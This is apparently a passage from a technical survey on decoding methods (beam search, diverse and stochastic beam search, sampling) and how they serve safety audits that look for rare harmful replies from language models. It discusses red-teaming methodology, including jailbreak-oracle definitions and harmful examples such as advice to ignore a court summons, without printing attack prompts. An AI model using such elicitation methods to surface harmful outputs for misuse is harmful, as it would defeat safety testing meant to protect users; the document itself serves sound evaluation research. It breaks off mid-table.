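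However, a representative output is not necessarily a good one. Single samples of English-to-German test translations averaged 20.5 on METEOR, another measure of similarity to a human translation, compared with 34.9 for beam search. Eikema and Aziz therefore tried minimum Bayes risk decoding, which draws several samples and picks the one most similar, on average, to the rest. An empty translation scores badly because it resembles none of the others. With 30 samples, this method beat beam search on average for Nepali and Sinhala test sentences (26.0 against 24.3) but not for German (34.4 against 37.1).

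Yoshida agrees that the mode is a poor summary of a model but doubts that its low probability explains why it is bad. The most likely translation of a given length also has a very low probability, yet it usually reads well. Yoshida argues instead that a few bad training examples can produce a bad mode even in a model that has learned its data perfectly.

Suppose that a sentence has 20 equally good translations, and that errors in the data replace a fraction ε of them with one of 10 bad outputs, chosen at random. Each good translation then has a probability of (1 − ε)/20, and each bad output has a probability of ε/10. A bad output becomes the mode, or most likely output, only if ε exceeds one third. If the task is instead to write an abstract for a scientific paper, and 2^100 good abstracts exist, the same calculation gives a threshold of about 7.9 × 10^−30. An error rate of one in a trillion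 is far above that threshold and would make a bad output the mode, although someone sampling from the model would see a bad output only about once in a trillion draws.

Real training data contain much more noise than that. Europarl, a collection of European Parliament proceedings, has 1.9 million German–English pairs, and about 0.39% of them (1 in 256) match German text with an empty English translation. A model that reproduced this rate would tend to make the empty translation its most likely output for any sentence with more than eight independent choices of wording. Developers can filter out empty translations, but cut-off ones are harder to catch. For example, one Europarl pair matches a whole German clause with just "And".

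Noise in the training data can't account for every case. Yoshida also trained a GPT-2 model to finish short stories, using a much cleaner dataset, and its most likely output was still empty for 28.7% of 1,571 stories. Yoshida attributes this to the model, which had probably kept some of the original GPT-2's tendencies about where texts end.

These explanations can all be true. A 1 in 10,000 chance of an empty translation may well be too high, as Stahlberg and Byrne's view implies, and still be so low that users hardly ever see one. Finding that the empty translation is the mode shows only that it is more likely than any single good translation. Comparing many samples with real text, as Eikema and Aziz did, is a better test of how a model usually behaves.

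### Searching with the bad outputs excluded

If a few bad outputs outrank many good ones, a search might do better by excluding the bad ones. Yoshida tested this by searching for the most likely output of a fixed length. For ten randomly chosen Chinese sentences whose most likely translation was empty, eight of the 12-token results were grammatical, even though the human translations were at least twice as long. For the story model, all 30 randomly selected fixed-length endings were grammatical and fitted the story.

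The approach worked less well on LLaMA-7B, a general language model with 7 billion parameters. When Yoshida blocked the empty output, 17.2% of the new most likely outputs were the same fragment of typesetting code. Excluding one bad output may just expose another, and banning a particular string may also remove it where it belongs.

Yoshida developed a form of beam search that also uses a classifier's estimate of whether the finished output will have a chosen property, such as being complete or relevant. A classifier trained on only 500 labelled examples clearly improved LLaMA-7B's outputs compared with ordinary beam search. But the property has to be chosen in advance, so this kind of search can only avoid faults somebody has already thought of.

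### Tasks with one right answer

The mode is much more reliable when a task has only one correct answer. In *Searching for Search Errors in Neural Morphological Inflection*, Forster, Meister and Cotterell (2021) ran exact search on models that produce the grammatical forms of words in 90 languages, such as the German genitive plural "Brüder" from "Bruder". With a Transformer, the type of network behind current language models, the mode was never empty. It had an average probability of about 54%, against about 0.14% for the empty output (both geometric means). Even greedy decoding found the mode more than 99% of the time.

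For a second type of model, a neural version of the hidden Markov model, the most likely output was empty in 2.03% of cases. These cases were concentrated in languages with little training data. The rate was 8.65% for languages with fewer than 1,000 training examples and almost zero for those with at least 10,000. For Zarma, a West African language with 56 examples, it was 81.25%.

Forster and colleagues conclude that neural networks are not inherently unsuited to generating language. They offer two possible reasons for the trouble in translation: a sentence has many correct translations, and even large training sets may be too small. Their results can't distinguish between them, because word forms are both less ambiguous than translations and easier to learn.

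A later experiment gives some support to the first reason. In *Jam or Cream First?*, Stahlberg and Kumar (2022) trained translation models so that correct wordings didn't have to compete for probability. Instead of using a softmax, their model scores each token separately, from 0 to 1, on whether it is a valid continuation, so two good translations can both score close to 1. With exact search, it reached 37.2 BLEU on English-to-German, compared with 15.6 for an ordinary model. With beam search of width 4, the two were about equal, at 38.9 and 39.4.

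The improvement depended on a training setting that limits how strongly the model learns to reject tokens other than the one in the human translation. When this setting was near 1, exact search did about as badly as on an ordinary model, so scoring tokens separately isn't enough to fix the problem. The separate scores also don't add up to one, so multiplying them along an output doesn't give the output's probability. An auditor who wants to know how often a reply appears still needs the ordinary probabilities.

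### Modes of instruction-tuned models

Training a model to follow instructions makes empty modes less common. Yoshida and colleagues compared LLaMA-7B with Alpaca and Guanaco, two existing versions of it trained to respond to users. Exact search found an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions with LLaMA, 16% with Alpaca and 7.7% with Guanaco. The average probability of an empty reply fell from about 1 in 9,000 for LLaMA to 1 in 400,000 for Guanaco.

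Whether the mode (the most likely output) was a proper reply depended on how open-ended the request was. When Alpaca was asked to recite the Declaration of Independence, its mode was 151 tokens from the preamble. When it was asked for a brief paragraph on the benefits of attending Arizona State University, its mode was empty. The recitation is long but has only one correct wording, whereas the paragraph could be written in countless ways.

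The tuned models also had other kinds of bad modes. For 46 of the 1,000 instructions, Alpaca's mode was a tag that marks a missing output, even though the tag appears only 28 times in Alpaca's 52,000 training examples. Some of Guanaco's modes only repeated a phrase from the question.

Refusals could become modes in the same way, because models tend to word them alike. Suppose a model refuses a request 1% of the time, always in the same sentence, and otherwise complies in one of a million equally likely wordings. Each compliant reply then has a probability of about one in a million, so a search for the mode would return the refusal, although 99% of users would get compliance. Yoshida raises this possibility but doesn't measure how often it occurs.

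Tuning also makes outputs more alike, which can bring the mode closer to a typical output. In July 2023, Yoshida asked GPT-4 20 times for a sonnet about language processing, and 18 of the replies began with "Upon". Of 20 haiku, 17 contained "whispers". Such a model's mode would probably share these features, though it could differ from most replies in other ways.

### Repetition loops

Searching for likely text can also produce repetitive text. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman et al., 2020, summarised by Yoshida) found this with beam search on GPT-2. Text written by people had a much lower probability per token, and the probability varied much more from one token to the next. The paper argues that maximising probability is the wrong aim for open-ended writing, since people don't try to write the most probable sentence.

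Repetition makes further repetition more likely, and once a model has written the same word 20 times, a 21st is almost certain. But the end-of-sequence token becomes less likely as the loop continues, so a finished output with a long loop usually has a low probability. Yoshida explains that beam search can still produce such a loop because it compares prefixes without accounting for how unlikely they are to end. A loop is therefore often the result of an imperfect search, whereas even a perfect search can return an empty output.

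With a length limit, the most likely output can be a repetitive loop, because an output that stops at the limit never needs the end-of-sequence token. A loop of 200 tokens with probability 0.99 each has a total probability of 13%, far higher than almost any varied text of that length could have. Length normalisation also favours loops, because each near-certain token raises the average log-probability per token.

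In *FOCUS & RePAIR*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) measured how often a Llama model repeats itself. They gave it 50-token openings from Wikipedia articles, had it write 200 more tokens, and counted a text as repetitive if one short phrase made up most of it. Greedy decoding produced repetitive text 26.6% of the time, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 produced it 5.9% of the time. After pruning, which removes parts of a network to reduce the compute it needs, and further training to repair the damage, the greedy rate rose to about 63%.

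They separate the risk of entering a loop from the risk of staying in it:

P(repetitive text) ≤ R × ρ^ℓ

Here R is the probability of entering a loop, ρ is the highest probability of staying in it for another token, and ℓ is the number of consecutive tokens in the loop that make a text count as repetitive. If ℓ is 100, a ρ of 0.99 gives a factor of 37%, and a ρ of 0.95 gives 0.6%. A small chance of escape at each token therefore prevents most long loops. Under greedy decoding, if the most likely token always continues the loop, ρ is 1 and there is no chance of escape.

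Small changes at the start of a loop can also prevent it. Lee and colleagues went back to where each loop began, replaced the first two tokens with alternatives from the model's top two candidates, and let the model continue. The rate of repetitive text fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% under sampling, so readable text can lie very close to a loop in the output tree.

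Newer chat models are less prone to loops. *Lempel-Ziv Penalty* (Ginart, Kodali and colleagues, 2025) reports that recent models from the leading developers mostly no longer need a repetition penalty, even with greedy decoding, though loops still occur in real use. Open reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before they answer, are more prone to loops. Users of DeepSeek's R1 and Qwen's QwQ generally need a temperature of at least 0.5 to 0.7 to avoid them, because lower temperatures bring sampling close to greedy decoding.

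Ginart and colleagues tested QwQ-32B and a 14-billion-parameter version of R1 on science and mathematics questions, with answers of up to 24,000 tokens. At low temperatures, up to about 4% of answers still looped under the usual repetition penalty, which lowers the score of every token that has already appeared. A penalty that grows with the number of previous uses did worse, because in long answers it eventually suppressed common tokens that the model needed. Their method penalises tokens that would extend a match with a passage in the last 512 tokens, and the penalty is smaller the further back the passage is. It reduced loops to practically zero without lowering test scores. An auditor who adds such a penalty is testing a different decoding scheme from the one users have.

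Wang, Zou and Min (2025), in *Solving LLM Repetition Problem in Production*, report that beam search can prevent repetition. Their company used a language model to explain the code of banking software, and in 75% to 80% of test runs the model kept repeating a rule, a function name or a closing statement until it reached the length limit. Beam search of width 5 eliminated the problem when used with early stopping, which ends the search as soon as five complete outputs exist. Without early stopping, the repetition rate was 60%.

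This result comes from one company's system, on tasks with a clear end. Early stopping helps only if five candidates finish, and in open-ended text all of the candidates may get stuck in loops, as GPT-2's often did. The three engineers credit early stopping with keeping varied candidates in the beam. A simpler explanation is that the search ends before looping candidates can score higher than the finished ones. If so, early stopping does not guarantee that the output is the most likely one.

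## Why the outputs in a beam resemble each other

Beam search returns a list of outputs, but reading the others rarely helps an auditor judge whether the most likely one is typical, because they usually resemble it. In image captioning, for example, Vijayakumar, Cogswell and colleagues found in *Diverse Beam Search* (2016) that the captions in a beam shared most of their path through the output tree and differed slightly at the end.

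### How one strong prefix fills the beam

Beam search ranks every prefix by its own probability, regardless of what else is in the beam. *Determinantal Beam Search* (2021) attributes the overlap between outputs to scoring candidates individually. If one prefix is much more likely than the rest, several of its continuations can reach the next round, filling places that continuations of other prefixes could have taken.

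Take the question about a court summons again, and suppose that a search of width 4 holds these prefixes after two tokens (the probabilities are invented):

| Prefix | Probability | Possible third tokens | Probability with the third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| No, you | 0.72 | must, should, cannot, need | 0.252, 0.216, 0.144, 0.108 |
| No, a | 0.18 | court, summons | 0.09, 0.09 |
| It depends | 0.07 | on | 0.07 |
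| Yes, you | 0.03 | can | 0.03 |

The four highest scores in the last column all belong to continuations of "No, you", so the next beam contains only those continuations. The search kept every opening for two rounds, then permanently dropped three of the four prefixes in the third, along with 28% of the probability.

The continuations of a single prefix can fill the beam more than once during a search. Each time, all earlier differences disappear, and the final outputs can differ only in what comes after that prefix. Trivial differences also last longer than important ones, because a choice between "a" and "the" often leaves two prefixes with similar probabilities and similar continuations, so both stay in the beam.

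Beam search can drop even a common opening. Suppose 60% of outputs start one way and 40% another, and every later prefix has two equally likely continuations. After two more tokens, the more common opening has four prefixes with a probability of 0.15 each, and the other has four with 0.10 each. A beam of width 4 keeps only the four most likely prefixes, so it drops the opening that 40% of users would see.

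### Whether a wider beam solves the problem

A wider beam has room for more prefixes, but the number it needs can grow exponentially. Suppose that 99% of replies open with "No" and 1% with "Yes", and that each later prefix has two continuations, with probabilities of 55% and 45%. After 20 more tokens, there are 2^20 prefixes that open with "No", and even the least likely of them is more likely than the best one that opens with "Yes". To keep a single "Yes" prefix, the beam needs one more place than that. With three continuations, at 36%, 33% and 31%, it needs 3^20 places plus one:

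| Tokens after the opening | Width needed, two continuations | Width needed, three continuations |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 33 | 244 |
| 10 | 1,025 | 59,050 |
| 20 | about 1 million | about 3.5 billion |

A search of width one million takes about as much computation as a million samples, of which about 10,000 would open with "Yes". An auditor who needed only one such reply would have a 95% chance of getting it from 300 samples.

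The calculation assumes that both openings lead to equally varied text. If "Yes" leads to a fixed sentence while the "No" replies keep splitting evenly in two, a width of 65 is enough. After six tokens, 64 "No" prefixes outrank the "Yes" prefix, but after seven, each "No" prefix has a probability below 1%, so the "Yes" prefix ranks first. Widening the beam can therefore find a rare reply that has one predictable wording, but it helps little when the rare reply can be worded in many ways.

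### Short answers

Beam search shows the range of very short answers better than sampling does. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2025) sampled ten answers per trivia question from Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model. When answers were two to four tokens long, 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one. Beam search never returns the same output twice, so its ten answers were all different.

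For one question about a disease, the ten samples included "cancer" four times and "breast cancer" three times, but never "tuberculosis", which was the beam's second entry with a probability of 15%. For another question, however, four of the beam's ten entries were "sixth", "6", "6th" and "six". Three more were versions of "ninth", two were versions of "seventh", and the last was a fragment, "no.".

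Fadeeva and colleagues estimated a model's confidence by measuring how much its other answers agreed with the one it gave. For short answers, generating the others with beam search gave better estimates than sampling them, but the advantage became negligible at about seven tokens. Only about 17% of samples were duplicates when answers had eight tokens or more, and most replies that interest a safety auditor are far longer than eight tokens.

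### Different wording, meaning and behaviour

The list with "sixth" and "6th" has ten wordings but only three clear answers. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026) distinguishes lexical diversity (variety in vocabulary) from semantic diversity (variety in meaning). Researchers often measure lexical diversity by counting distinct n-grams (runs of n consecutive words). To measure semantic diversity, they convert each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculate the distances between the embeddings. An auditor also needs diversity of behaviour, which means that a judge reaches different verdicts on different outputs.

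Suppose that the judge looks for replies that tell the user to ignore a summons, and that two methods return these lists:

| Method A | Method B |
|---|---|
| You can't ignore a court summons. | You can't ignore a court summons. |
| You can't ignore the court summons. | Courts punish people who skip hearings. |
| You can ignore a court summons. | Please reply before your deadline passes. |

Method B's outputs are more varied than Method A's in both wording and meaning, but only Method A found the harmful reply. All 18 words in Method B's outputs are different, and its sentences give a rule, a consequence and a piece of advice. Method A's outputs contain only 8 different words out of 18.

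Grouping real outputs by meaning can also fail to separate them by behaviour. Shi, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model*, generated 100 answers to one mathematics problem and sorted them into ten groups by meaning. Only 22 answers were correct, and they were spread over nine of the ten groups, so the grouping would be little help in finding correct answers.

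Refusals may be easier to separate from harmful replies. *Exposing Long-Tail Safety Failures in Large Language Models* (Hajra, Nandi and Chakraborty, 2026) plots the embeddings of 1,024 replies to each of several harmful requests. The harmful replies mostly formed clusters away from the safe ones, with some overlap. A search for different meanings is therefore more likely to find replies that aren't refusals than a search for different words. It can still miss a harmful reply that differs from a safe one by a single "not".

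### Diverse beam search

Vijayakumar and colleagues make the outputs compete for more than probability. Their algorithm, diverse beam search, divides the beam into groups that take turns at every step. The first group performs an ordinary step of beam search. Each later group does the same, but with a penalty for tokens that earlier groups have just chosen:

score = log P(prefix) − λ × n

Here n is the number of prefixes in earlier groups that added the same token at the same position, and λ is the penalty strength. Each earlier use of a token multiplies its probability weight by e^−λ, which is 0.45 when λ is 0.8.

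If the openings "No", "It" and "Yes" have probabilities of 0.90, 0.07 and 0.03, and each group holds one prefix, the first group picks "No". The penalty then lowers the weight of "No" to 0.40 for the second group, 0.18 for the third, 0.08 for the fourth and 0.04 for the fifth. The fifth group is therefore the first to pick "It", and the eighth is the first to pick "Yes". With a stronger penalty, the rare openings appear in earlier groups.

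Values of λ between 0.2 and 0.8 worked well on most of the tasks that Vijayakumar and colleagues tried, while very high values produced ungrammatical text. Hajra and colleagues instead got mostly empty outputs when they asked a Llama 2 chat model for 64 outputs per prompt. Only about 22 of the 64 contained any text at a penalty strength of 1, and about 11 did at 4 or more. They blame the penalty's effect on single tokens, which can disrupt a sentence without leading to a new idea.

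The penalty is also easy to avoid with superficial changes. If one group has "No, you must reply", another can have "Well, no, you must reply". Every repeated word is one position later, so the penalty doesn't apply. Vijayakumar and colleagues tested alternatives, including a penalty on repeated n-grams wherever they occur and one that also covers words with similar meanings. The simple version still produced the lists whose best caption was closest to human captions.

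On two captioning datasets, diverse beam search produced 2.4 and 2.9 times as many distinct four-word sequences, relative to text length, as ordinary beam search. People who compared captions from the two methods preferred the diverse one about half the time for simple images and 84% of the time for complex ones. The method needs little extra computation because it divides the same total beam width among groups. These tests used recurrent networks, an older design than the one behind current language models.

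Diverse beam search guarantees only that its best output is at least as likely as the best output from an ordinary beam the size of one group. If each group holds one prefix, as Vijayakumar and colleagues recommend, that ordinary beam is greedy decoding. The groups' outputs may not differ in meaning or behaviour, and two groups can even return the same text if the model gives each token such a high probability that the penalty never changes a choice.

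The list from diverse beam search also doesn't show how often the model would produce each kind of output, because the penalty depends on what other groups chose. In one test, Fadeeva and colleagues calculated a confidence measure from the outputs of ordinary and diverse beam search, weighting the outputs by probability in both cases. On a scale where random guessing scores zero, the measure scored 0.58 with ordinary beam search and below zero with diverse beam search at all eight settings.

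### Diversity on recent models

On newer models, diverse beam search often produces less variety than plain sampling. Hajra and colleagues generated 64 outputs per prompt with each method and measured the variety among the harmful ones. For HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, they report:

| Model | Distinct word pairs, plain sampling | Distinct word pairs, diverse beam search | Distance in meaning, plain sampling | Distance in meaning, diverse beam search |
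|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 57% | 44% | 0.20 | 0.14 |
| Llama 2 13B Chat | 54% | 39% | 0.24 | 0.16 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 58% | 38% | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Qwen3 14B Instruct | 55% | 43% | 0.22 | 0.19 |

Plain sampling also led on both measures for three other sets of requests, except that diverse beam search did slightly better on the meaning measure for Qwen3 on one of them. Each method's averages include only the prompts for which it gave at least two harmful outputs, so the two methods were not measured on exactly the same prompts. Diverse beam search found a harmful output for fewer prompts on average.

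*A Model of Diverse Sampling from Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result on ordinary web text. Diverse beam search with ten groups and a penalty strength of 1 produced high-quality text but had the lowest diversity of all the methods compared, in both tokens and meaning. Determinantal beam search, which scores candidates as a set and penalizes overlap, matched the diversity of sampling only when its text quality fell sharply. The version tested measures overlap in pairs of neighbouring tokens, so it too can reward candidates that express the same idea in different words.

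In contrast, Shi and colleagues found that diverse beam search often did better than independent sampling on Qwen2.5 3B. On reasoning, question answering and translation tasks, they counted the questions for which at least one of several outputs was correct. The tasks may explain the difference, because a correct answer is often among a model's more likely outputs, which beam search favors, whereas safety training has made harmful replies unlikely.

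Shi and colleagues also tried to make the search itself favor outputs that differ in meaning. This is hardest at the start of an output, where a few tokens carry so little information that all the embeddings lie close together. One strong prefix can then fill the beam before the meanings separate. Their method first assigns each group a different direction in embedding space, then pushes the groups apart with increasing strength. With 25 outputs per question, it raised the share of questions with a correct answer by 1.4% to 5.2%, depending on the task.

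### Stochastic beam search

*Stochastic Beams and Where to Find Them* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2019) uses random noise instead of a penalty. Its algorithm, stochastic beam search, returns a random sample of the model's outputs with no repeats.

The noise follows the Gumbel distribution. A computer generates each value by drawing a number u at random between 0 and 1 and calculating −log(−log u). If it added a separate value to the log-probability of every possible output, the output with the highest total would be a random draw that follows the model's probabilities exactly. The outputs with the k highest totals would be k draws without replacement, equivalent to repeatedly drawing an output, removing it and rescaling the remaining probabilities to add up to one.

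Nobody can list every output, but the tree makes this unnecessary. Define a prefix's noisy score as the highest total among all outputs that start with it. This maximum also follows a Gumbel distribution, centred on the prefix's log-probability, so the search can draw it before it has seen any of those outputs. It then works down the tree:

1. Draw a noisy score for the root.
2. For each prefix in the beam, draw a noisy score for every possible next token, then adjust these scores so that the highest equals the prefix's own.
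3. Keep the k extended prefixes with the highest noisy scores, and repeat until the outputs are complete.

If the prefix has score G and the highest new score is Z, the adjustment changes each new score g to −log(e^−G − e^−Z + e^−g).

A prefix's noisy score equals the highest noisy score among its completions, whereas its probability is only an upper bound on theirs. A prefix outside the top k therefore can't lead to a top-k output, so the search can safely discard it. Drawing prefixes at random in each round would not work as well, because an unlikely prefix would have to be drawn again at every token and would appear far less often than the model's probabilities imply.

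In the earlier example, where one opening has a 60% probability and the other 40%, an ordinary beam of width 4 always drops the 40% opening. A stochastic beam of the same width drops it only about 13% of the time, if no single output has much probability.

Sampling without replacement is most useful when one output dominates. Suppose a model gives the same refusal 90% of the time, 1% of its replies are harmful, and its replies other than the refusal are worded in countless ways. Ten ordinary samples have about a 10% chance of including a harmful reply. Ten draws without replacement almost certainly include the refusal once, which leaves nine draws for the other replies. A tenth of those replies are harmful, so the chance of finding at least one rises to 61%.

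This harmful reply is now overrepresented, but the auditor can correct for that. Kool and colleagues give a formula that, with the judge's verdict h, estimates the behaviour probability:

estimate = the sum, over the sampled outputs, of h(output) × P(output) / q(output)

q(output) = 1 − exp(−P(output) × e^−κ)

Here κ is the lowest noisy total in the beam. The sum leaves out the output with that total, so an auditor who wants ten outputs needs a width of 11. The estimate is unbiased: its average over many runs equals the true value. A very likely output has a weight of about its own probability, while each unlikely one has a weight of about e^κ and so also represents similar outputs that the search did not draw. In the example, the refusal has a weight of about 0.9 and each of the other nine outputs has a weight of roughly 0.011. If one of those nine is harmful, the estimate is close to the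 true 1%.

A single run can be far from that average, and Kool and colleagues found that the unbiased estimate varied a lot. They preferred to divide it by the sum of the weights P/q, which makes it slightly biased but steadier. They used this normalized estimate to measure the average quality of a translation model's outputs for three sentences. At temperatures below 0.5, it varied much less than an estimate from plain samples, but at 0.5 the two varied about equally, since removing duplicates helps only when there would have been many.

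*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (2026) describes diverse and stochastic beam search as too computationally demanding for generating text in large volumes. However, Kool and colleagues calculate that stochastic beam search needs about as much computation as drawing the same number of plain samples, apart from managing the beam. In their translation tests, stochastic beam search also produced more varied wording than diverse beam search at the same quality.

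Stochastic beam search guarantees that its outputs are distinct, but not that they are varied. Two outputs may differ by only a comma, and if a model can word a refusal in a thousand ways, refusals can fill the whole sample. If every reply has millions of possible wordings, plain sampling rarely produces duplicates, so a stochastic beam would miss a rare behaviour about as often as the same number of plain samples.

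## The probability of one output and the probability of a behaviour

A search for likely outputs tends to return similar ones, and the most likely of them may be unlike the model's usual replies. Whether it can still find harmful replies is a separate matter. The case against using it for that purpose has four steps:

1. An audit looks for a behaviour, which is a set of outputs.
2. A likelihood search ranks outputs one at a time.
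3. A rare behaviour often consists of many outputs, each of them very unlikely.
4. A likelihood search can therefore miss a behaviour that plain sampling would soon reveal.

The conclusion depends mostly on how many outputs share a behaviour's probability, and that number varies enormously.

### Why audits look for sets of outputs

Advice to ignore a court summons can be worded in many ways, and even a single wording can correspond to several outputs, because different token sequences can spell the same text. Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022), in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, point out that GPT-2 can produce "The" as four different token sequences, ranging from a single token to one token per letter. About 3% of GPT-2's random samples contained a token sequence other than the standard one for the same text.

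Some auditors do ask about single outputs. In *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing*, Lin, Suri and colleagues (2025) define the "jailbreak oracle problem" as deciding whether any harmful output has a probability above a threshold, given a model, a prompt and a decoding scheme. Any single long output is unlikely, so the threshold depends on length. It equals a chosen fraction, ε, of the average probability of randomly sampled text of the same length.

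A model that often misbehaves can pass this test. Suppose a model has 10,000 possible refusals with a probability of 9.5 × 10^−5 each, and 50,000 possible harmful outputs with a probability of 10^−6 each, all of the same length. Refusals then make up 95% of its replies and harmful outputs 5%. A randomly sampled reply has an average probability of about 9 × 10^−5. If ε is 0.1, the threshold is 9 × 10^−6 and no harmful output reaches it. If ε is 0.01, the threshold is 9 × 10^−7 and all 50,000 harmful outputs exceed it.

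Jones and colleagues faced the same choice when they forecast how often models would explain how to make dangerous chemicals. They could compute the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions in a single pass through the model, but they concede that this may not reflect the chance that the model gives useful instructions. Repeated sampling estimates that chance more accurately but takes far more computation.

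### Ranking outputs one at a time

An answer's probability is split among its possible wordings, so a worse answer with only one common wording can outrank every wording of a better one. Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) correct for this in *Surface Form Competition* by adjusting each option's score for how likely its wording is anyway in the context of the task. This helps to choose among listed answers but doesn't give the probability of a behaviour.

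A search can avoid some of this competition if the auditor can describe the behaviour as a pattern. Kuchnik and colleagues' system, ReLM, takes a regular expression (a formal description of a set of strings) and searches only the part of the output tree that matches it. *Replicating ReLM Results* (2025) explains that ReLM's shortest-path mode finds the most probable matching strings first. In one test, Kuchnik and colleagues had GPT-2 XL complete a sentence about George Washington's date of birth and searched all strings made up of a month, a day and a year. The model's most probable date was 4 July 1732, and the correct date, 22 February 1732, was among the top ten.

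A search restricted to a regular expression excludes refusals, so they can't crowd out the behaviour. This method suits dates, web addresses and lists of insults. But no regular expression covers every way of telling someone to ignore a summons. For a behaviour like that, an ordinary likelihood search has to produce each reply before a judge can classify it, and most of the search effort goes to harmless replies.

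### How many outputs share a behaviour

Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) collected the largest relevant set of samples in *PosteriorBench*. For each of 20 prompts, they drew 50 million replies from a small Qwen model and checked them for seven simple behaviours, such as profanity or a Chinese character in a reply to an English prompt. They then chose 21 pairs of a prompt and a behaviour, in which the probability of the behaviour ranged from about one in 100,000 to one in 10. For each pair, they set aside 250 replies that showed the behaviour and used other such replies to train models.

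None of the held-out replies appeared in any of the training sets. With the largest budget, the training set for the median pair held 1,221 replies. A single reply that accounted for 1% of the behaviour's probability would have had a 92% chance of appearing in both that training set and the held-out set. The evidence is weaker for the rarest behaviours, whose training sets held only about 30 replies. That is enough to rule out a reply that accounts for 10% of the behaviour's probability, but not one that accounts for 1%.

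The conditions favoured variety. Xun and colleagues sampled from the full vocabulary at a temperature of 1, and a swear word can occur almost anywhere in a reply. Bell and Fonseca used a temperature of 0.5, considered only the 30 most likely tokens at each step, and limited outputs to 30 tokens. For the dangerous answers that they found by plain sampling, they report the average length-normalised probability. Raising it to the 30th power gives a rough probability for one answer of the maximum length. Dividing the behaviour's frequency by that figure shows how many such answers would account for it:

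| Model and question | Dangerous answers in 1,000 samples | Normalised probability | Probability of one 30-token answer | Answers needed to account for the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, ignoring a court summons | 6 | 0.50 | 1 in 1 billion | 6 million |
| Llama, using "12345" as a password | 3 | 0.57 | 1 in 25 million | 74,000 |
| Mistral, taking twenty Tylenol pills | 5 | 0.77 | 1 in 2,200 | 11 |

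These figures are accurate to an order of magnitude at best. Each row is based on a handful of answers, some of which may have been shorter than 30 tokens, and one answer can be much more likely than the rest without the average showing it. Still, a behaviour that occurs in about 0.5% of replies may be made up of a dozen different outputs or several million.

Alignment tuning reduces the number of plausible next tokens, so it should leave fewer plausible outputs and make each one more likely. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which includes a later version of the study by Yang and colleagues, adds that step-by-step reasoning extends this effect to later parts of the output. But both studies measure the branching factor on typical outputs, and typical outputs for a dangerous question are mostly safe. Neither measures how predictable the text becomes after an unusual opening, which the table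 suggests differs a lot between models.

### Deriving the comparison

Let P be the probability of the behaviour and q the probability of the most likely output that shows it. P is the sum of the probabilities of all outputs that show the behaviour, and q is one term in that sum, so q can't be larger than P.

Plain sampling needs 1/P draws on average to find the first example. Exact enumeration lists outputs from the most likely to the least, so it finds the behaviour when it reaches the output with probability q. Everything on the list up to that point has a probability of at least q. Since the probabilities of all outputs add up to one, the list can't hold more than 1/q outputs:

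average number of samples = 1/P ≤ 1/q

number of outputs enumerated = rank of the likeliest harmful output ≤ 1/q

If q is one in a million, enumeration needs at most a million outputs and sampling needs at most a million on average, though either may need far fewer. Sampling needs fewer draws when the behaviour has many other members, because they all add to P, but these don't help enumeration, which has to reach only the likeliest member. If the harmless outputs are so varied that few of them individually exceed q, enumeration reaches that member sooner. This variety doesn't help sampling, because harmless outputs take up the same share of the draws however many wordings they have. Enumeration therefore needs fewer outputs than sampling does on average when the likeliest member's rank is lower than 1/P.

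*Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues, 2018) proves a version of this result that counts steps in the tree instead of complete outputs. For targets at depth d, its enumeration method expands at most d/q nodes, and sampling to that depth expands at most d/P on average. The two bounds have the same form because at most 1/q prefixes of any one length can have a probability of at least q.

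Their method ranks each node by its depth divided by its probability. They show that ranking by probability alone could fail completely, because the search might follow an endless chain of near-certain steps and never try anything else. A language model stuck in a repetition loop could produce such a chain if its outputs had no length limit.

They also give an example in which enumeration does very badly. Every node has two equally likely branches, and half of the nodes at depth d are targets. Enumeration has to expand at least 2^d nodes, about a million when d is 20, whereas a random path of 20 steps has a 50% chance of hitting a target.

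Enumeration did better on real puzzles, however. Orseau and colleagues compared it with sampling on 1,000 levels of Sokoban, a game in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares, and used a neural network to give each move a probability. Enumeration solved all the levels, while the sampling methods solved at most about 90%. The enumeration program could skip any position it had already reached by a more probable route. A search of a language model's outputs can't use this shortcut, because the model's next-token probabilities depend on the whole prefix.

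### Two opposite cases

In the earlier example of a model with 10,000 refusals and 50,000 harmful outputs, enumeration lists every refusal before it reaches a harmful output at rank 10,001. Sampling finds a harmful output after 20 draws on average and has a 95% chance of finding one within 59. An auditor who read the 10,000 most likely outputs would have covered 95% of the replies that users receive but seen no harmful ones. A random sample of 20 outputs would have had a 64% chance of including at least one.

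Lin and colleagues argue that random sampling is ineffective because it concentrates on high-probability outputs, while harmful replies are often among the unlikely ones. In this example, each harmful output is 95 times less likely than each refusal, but there are so many harmful outputs that sampling finds one quickly. An output's low probability is therefore a poor guide to how soon sampling will find something like it. Their objection does hold when the behaviour as a whole is rare.

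Suppose one harmful output has a probability of 0.01 and every other output is less likely. Enumeration finds it first. Sampling takes 100 draws on average to find it, and about 300 for a 95% chance of finding it. Cooper and colleagues also give the figure of 300. Memorised text often resembles this case.

The saving in computation can be larger than one would expect from the number of outputs. Suppose the harmful output has 50 tokens, and the refusals share an opening with a probability of 0.99 and then split evenly in two at each token. Best-first search must expand 127 refusal prefixes before the rest fall below 0.01. It needs about 180 runs of the model, compared with about 5,000 for 100 samples of 50 tokens each.

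An auditor rarely knows in advance which case applies. Splitting the computation equally between the two methods keeps the total to at most about twice what the faster method would have needed alone.

### How beam search loses a likely output

The bound on enumeration assumes that the search keeps every prefix it may need later, but beam search can discard even the start of the most likely output.

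Suppose that a harmful opening has a probability of 0.01 and that each later token on its likeliest path has a probability of 0.9. Refusals have a combined probability of 0.99 and, after their first token, split evenly in two at each step:

| Tokens after the opening | Harmful prefix | Each refusal prefix | Refusal prefixes ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00% | 99.00% | 1 |
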